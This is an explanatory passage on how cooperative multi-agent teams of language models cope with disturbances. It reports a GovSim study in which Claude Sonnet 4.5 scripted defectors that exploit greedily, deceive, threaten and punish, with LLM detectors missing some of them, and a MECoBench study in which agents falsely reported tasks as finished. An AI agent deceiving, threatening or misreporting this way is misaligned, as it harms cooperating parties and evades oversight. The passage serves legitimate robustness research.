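Training a team on one disturbance may also prepare it poorly for another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2025)* covers more than 82,000 experiments with 13 types of disturbance. Training settings that improved cooperation also helped teams under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. Teams that coped with random errors in every agent's actions could fail when just one agent received faulty observations.

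### A member who keeps taking too much

A group can absorb some overuse if it has slack, meaning that it normally takes less than the resource can supply. Suppose five agents share a lake that supplies 50 units of fish a round, and each takes 10, which leaves no slack. If one agent starts taking 20, the total rises to 60 and the stock shrinks. The other four can stop the decline only by cutting their catch to (50 − 20) / 4 = 7.5 units each.

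That rescue rewards the defector, which now gets 20 units a round for as long as the others hold back, and so gives the others a reason to defect too. If a second agent takes 20, the remaining three can take only 3.3 units each. If a third does, the three defectors want 60 units between them, and the other two can't save the stock even by taking nothing.

With slack, the same group has more time to respond. If all five normally take 8 units, one of them can increase its catch to 18 without harming the stock, but the group normally leaves those 10 extra units uncaught every round.

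Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, tested what one uncooperative agent does to a group of four in GovSim, the set of resource games that includes the fishery. They drew up six types of behaviour:

- **Greedy exploitation:** the agent takes more than its share.
- **Strategic deception:** it makes cooperative promises that it plans to break.
- **Threat:** it demands a large share and promises to ruin the resource if anyone objects.
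- **Punishment:** it harms those who break a rule, even at a cost to itself.
- **First-mover advantage:** it acts early, so that the others have to accept what is left.
- **Panic buying:** it takes too much because it expects the others to do so first.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans for the behaviour being tested, each setting out how much to catch and what message to send in each of the twelve rounds. It discarded plans that broke the rules and chose the best of the rest, based on how well each fitted the behaviour, how much it would gain, how hard it would be to detect and how persuasive its messages were. It then revised the plan after every round. Three people checked 30 of the fishery runs and recognised the intended behaviour in 29. This confirms that the agents followed their instructions, but it doesn't show that ordinary agents would behave in these ways.

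The table shows how many of the twelve rounds the resource lasted and what share of catches were above the sustainable amount. The figures with a defector are averages over the six behaviours.

| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one defector | Overuse, all cooperative | Overuse, one defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
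| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

Only the two GPT models' cooperative groups were perfectly stable, though Kulshreshtha and colleagues describe cooperative groups in general that way. Mistral-7B groups failed in the first round with or without a defector. Groups with a defector did not always collapse, since those using GPT-5-mini and Mistral-Large lasted all twelve rounds in 20% of runs.

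In a deliberate stress test, greedy and first-mover agents destroyed the resource fastest. Deceptive agents took longer, and groups with a punisher lasted longest, because the punisher cooperated until someone else broke its rule. When the researchers used only the first step of their method, without selecting or revising plans, the group's overall health was 51% of its normal level, compared with 16% under the full method.

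The other agents could have done more to save the fishery. In the cooperative GPT groups, each agent caught an average of 120 units over twelve rounds, or 10 a round, so a group of four left 10 of the lake's 50 units unused. In the greedy plan that the researchers print, the defector takes 25. If the other three kept taking 10 each, the total would be 55, so they would need to cut back only to 8.3 each to stay within 50. The greedy agent's messages were openly selfish, so the others had plenty of warning.

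### Who pays to save the stock

In the group of five, the four cooperators can compensate for the defector, punish it or exclude it. The table shows what each agent would get per round under some simple assumptions. Punishment here is a fine of 12 units, and each cooperator gives up 1 unit to impose it.

| Response | Each cooperator | Defector | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, until the collapse | 20, until the collapse | Collapses |
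| Compensate | 7.5 | 20 | Survives |
| Punish, and the defector gives in | 10, once it gives in | 10, once it gives in | Survives |
| Punish and compensate, and the defector carries on | 6.5 | 8 | Survives |
| Exclude | 12.5 | 0 | Survives |

To compensate, the cooperators together give up 10 units a round indefinitely. They also face a new dilemma among themselves, because each would prefer the others to make the cuts. But compensation works immediately and requires no power over the defector. The cooperators don't need to know who is responsible, since they can see that the stock is falling.

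Punishment can use fewer resources because it ends once the defector gives in. It only works on an agent that responds to incentives, and the bot in the apple game would have kept harvesting however heavily it was punished. The agent that punishes also has to use its own resources, while everyone shares the benefit.

The form of the punishment matters too, because a fine leaves the fish in the lake, while punishing by taking more fish uses them up. In one of Kulshreshtha and colleagues' plans, the punisher announces that if anyone takes more than 8 units, it will take 40 every round from then on. Each of the four agents could sustainably take 12.5, so this rule would punish harmless catches. Once triggered, it would leave the other three only 3.3 units each if they wanted to save the fishery.

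Exclusion looks best in the table because a member of a fishery only takes from the stock. In a team that shares work, removing a member also removes its skills and knowledge. An agent excluded by mistake loses everything, while a mistaken fine can be repaid. The other members may also refuse to remove anyone, as Rehm's groups usually did when they voted on it.

In the apple game, equality fell slightly when players could communicate. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest this happened because the players were keeping the greedy bot away from the apples. Equality is one of the four measures in the resilience score, so a group can lose points for excluding the bot even when doing so protects its trees.

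Punishment and exclusion depend on identifying the right agent. In the 2026 version of their paper, Kulshreshtha and colleagues add tests of detectors based on language models. The detectors caught some uncooperative behaviours, but others remained largely undetectable.

### Wrong or missing information

Bad information usually disrupts a team less than a defector does, because teammates have no reason to hide the truth from each other. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of bad information in MECoBench, their set of household tasks. Agents normally start with a list of places where each object might be. In one variation, the researchers added 30% more locations, all false. In another, they removed the locations. A pair of agents had the same total number of steps as a single agent. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

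| Model | Correct list, one agent | Correct list, pair | False entries, one agent | False entries, pair | No list, one agent | No list, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 91.7% | 76.0% | 82.3% | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 21.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.4% | 88.5% | 78.1% | 81.3% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

Pairs did at least as well as single agents in every case, so collaboration survived the disturbance. Liu and colleagues also conclude that a second agent helps most when information is misleading, but this is clear only for GPT-5-mini, whose pairs lost 9 percentage points to the false entries while single agents lost 15. With Qwen3.5-9B, pairs and single agents lost the same amount, and with Qwen3-VL-32B, pairs lost slightly more.

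Removing the list did far more damage, and adding a second agent barely reduced that damage. With 96 tasks, the GPT-5-mini pairs' 2-point advantage amounts to two tasks. The information was also wrong or missing from the start of each run, so the test measures how well teams tolerate bad information, not how they recover when good information suddenly fails.

Teammates can also spread an error. In 1–1.5% of runs, an agent wrongly believed that the whole task was finished and told the others, who might then stop working. Liu and colleagues report that this error cut the success rate by 73.7% when agents could work anywhere, and by 40.9% when each agent had its own area and had to pass objects to the others.
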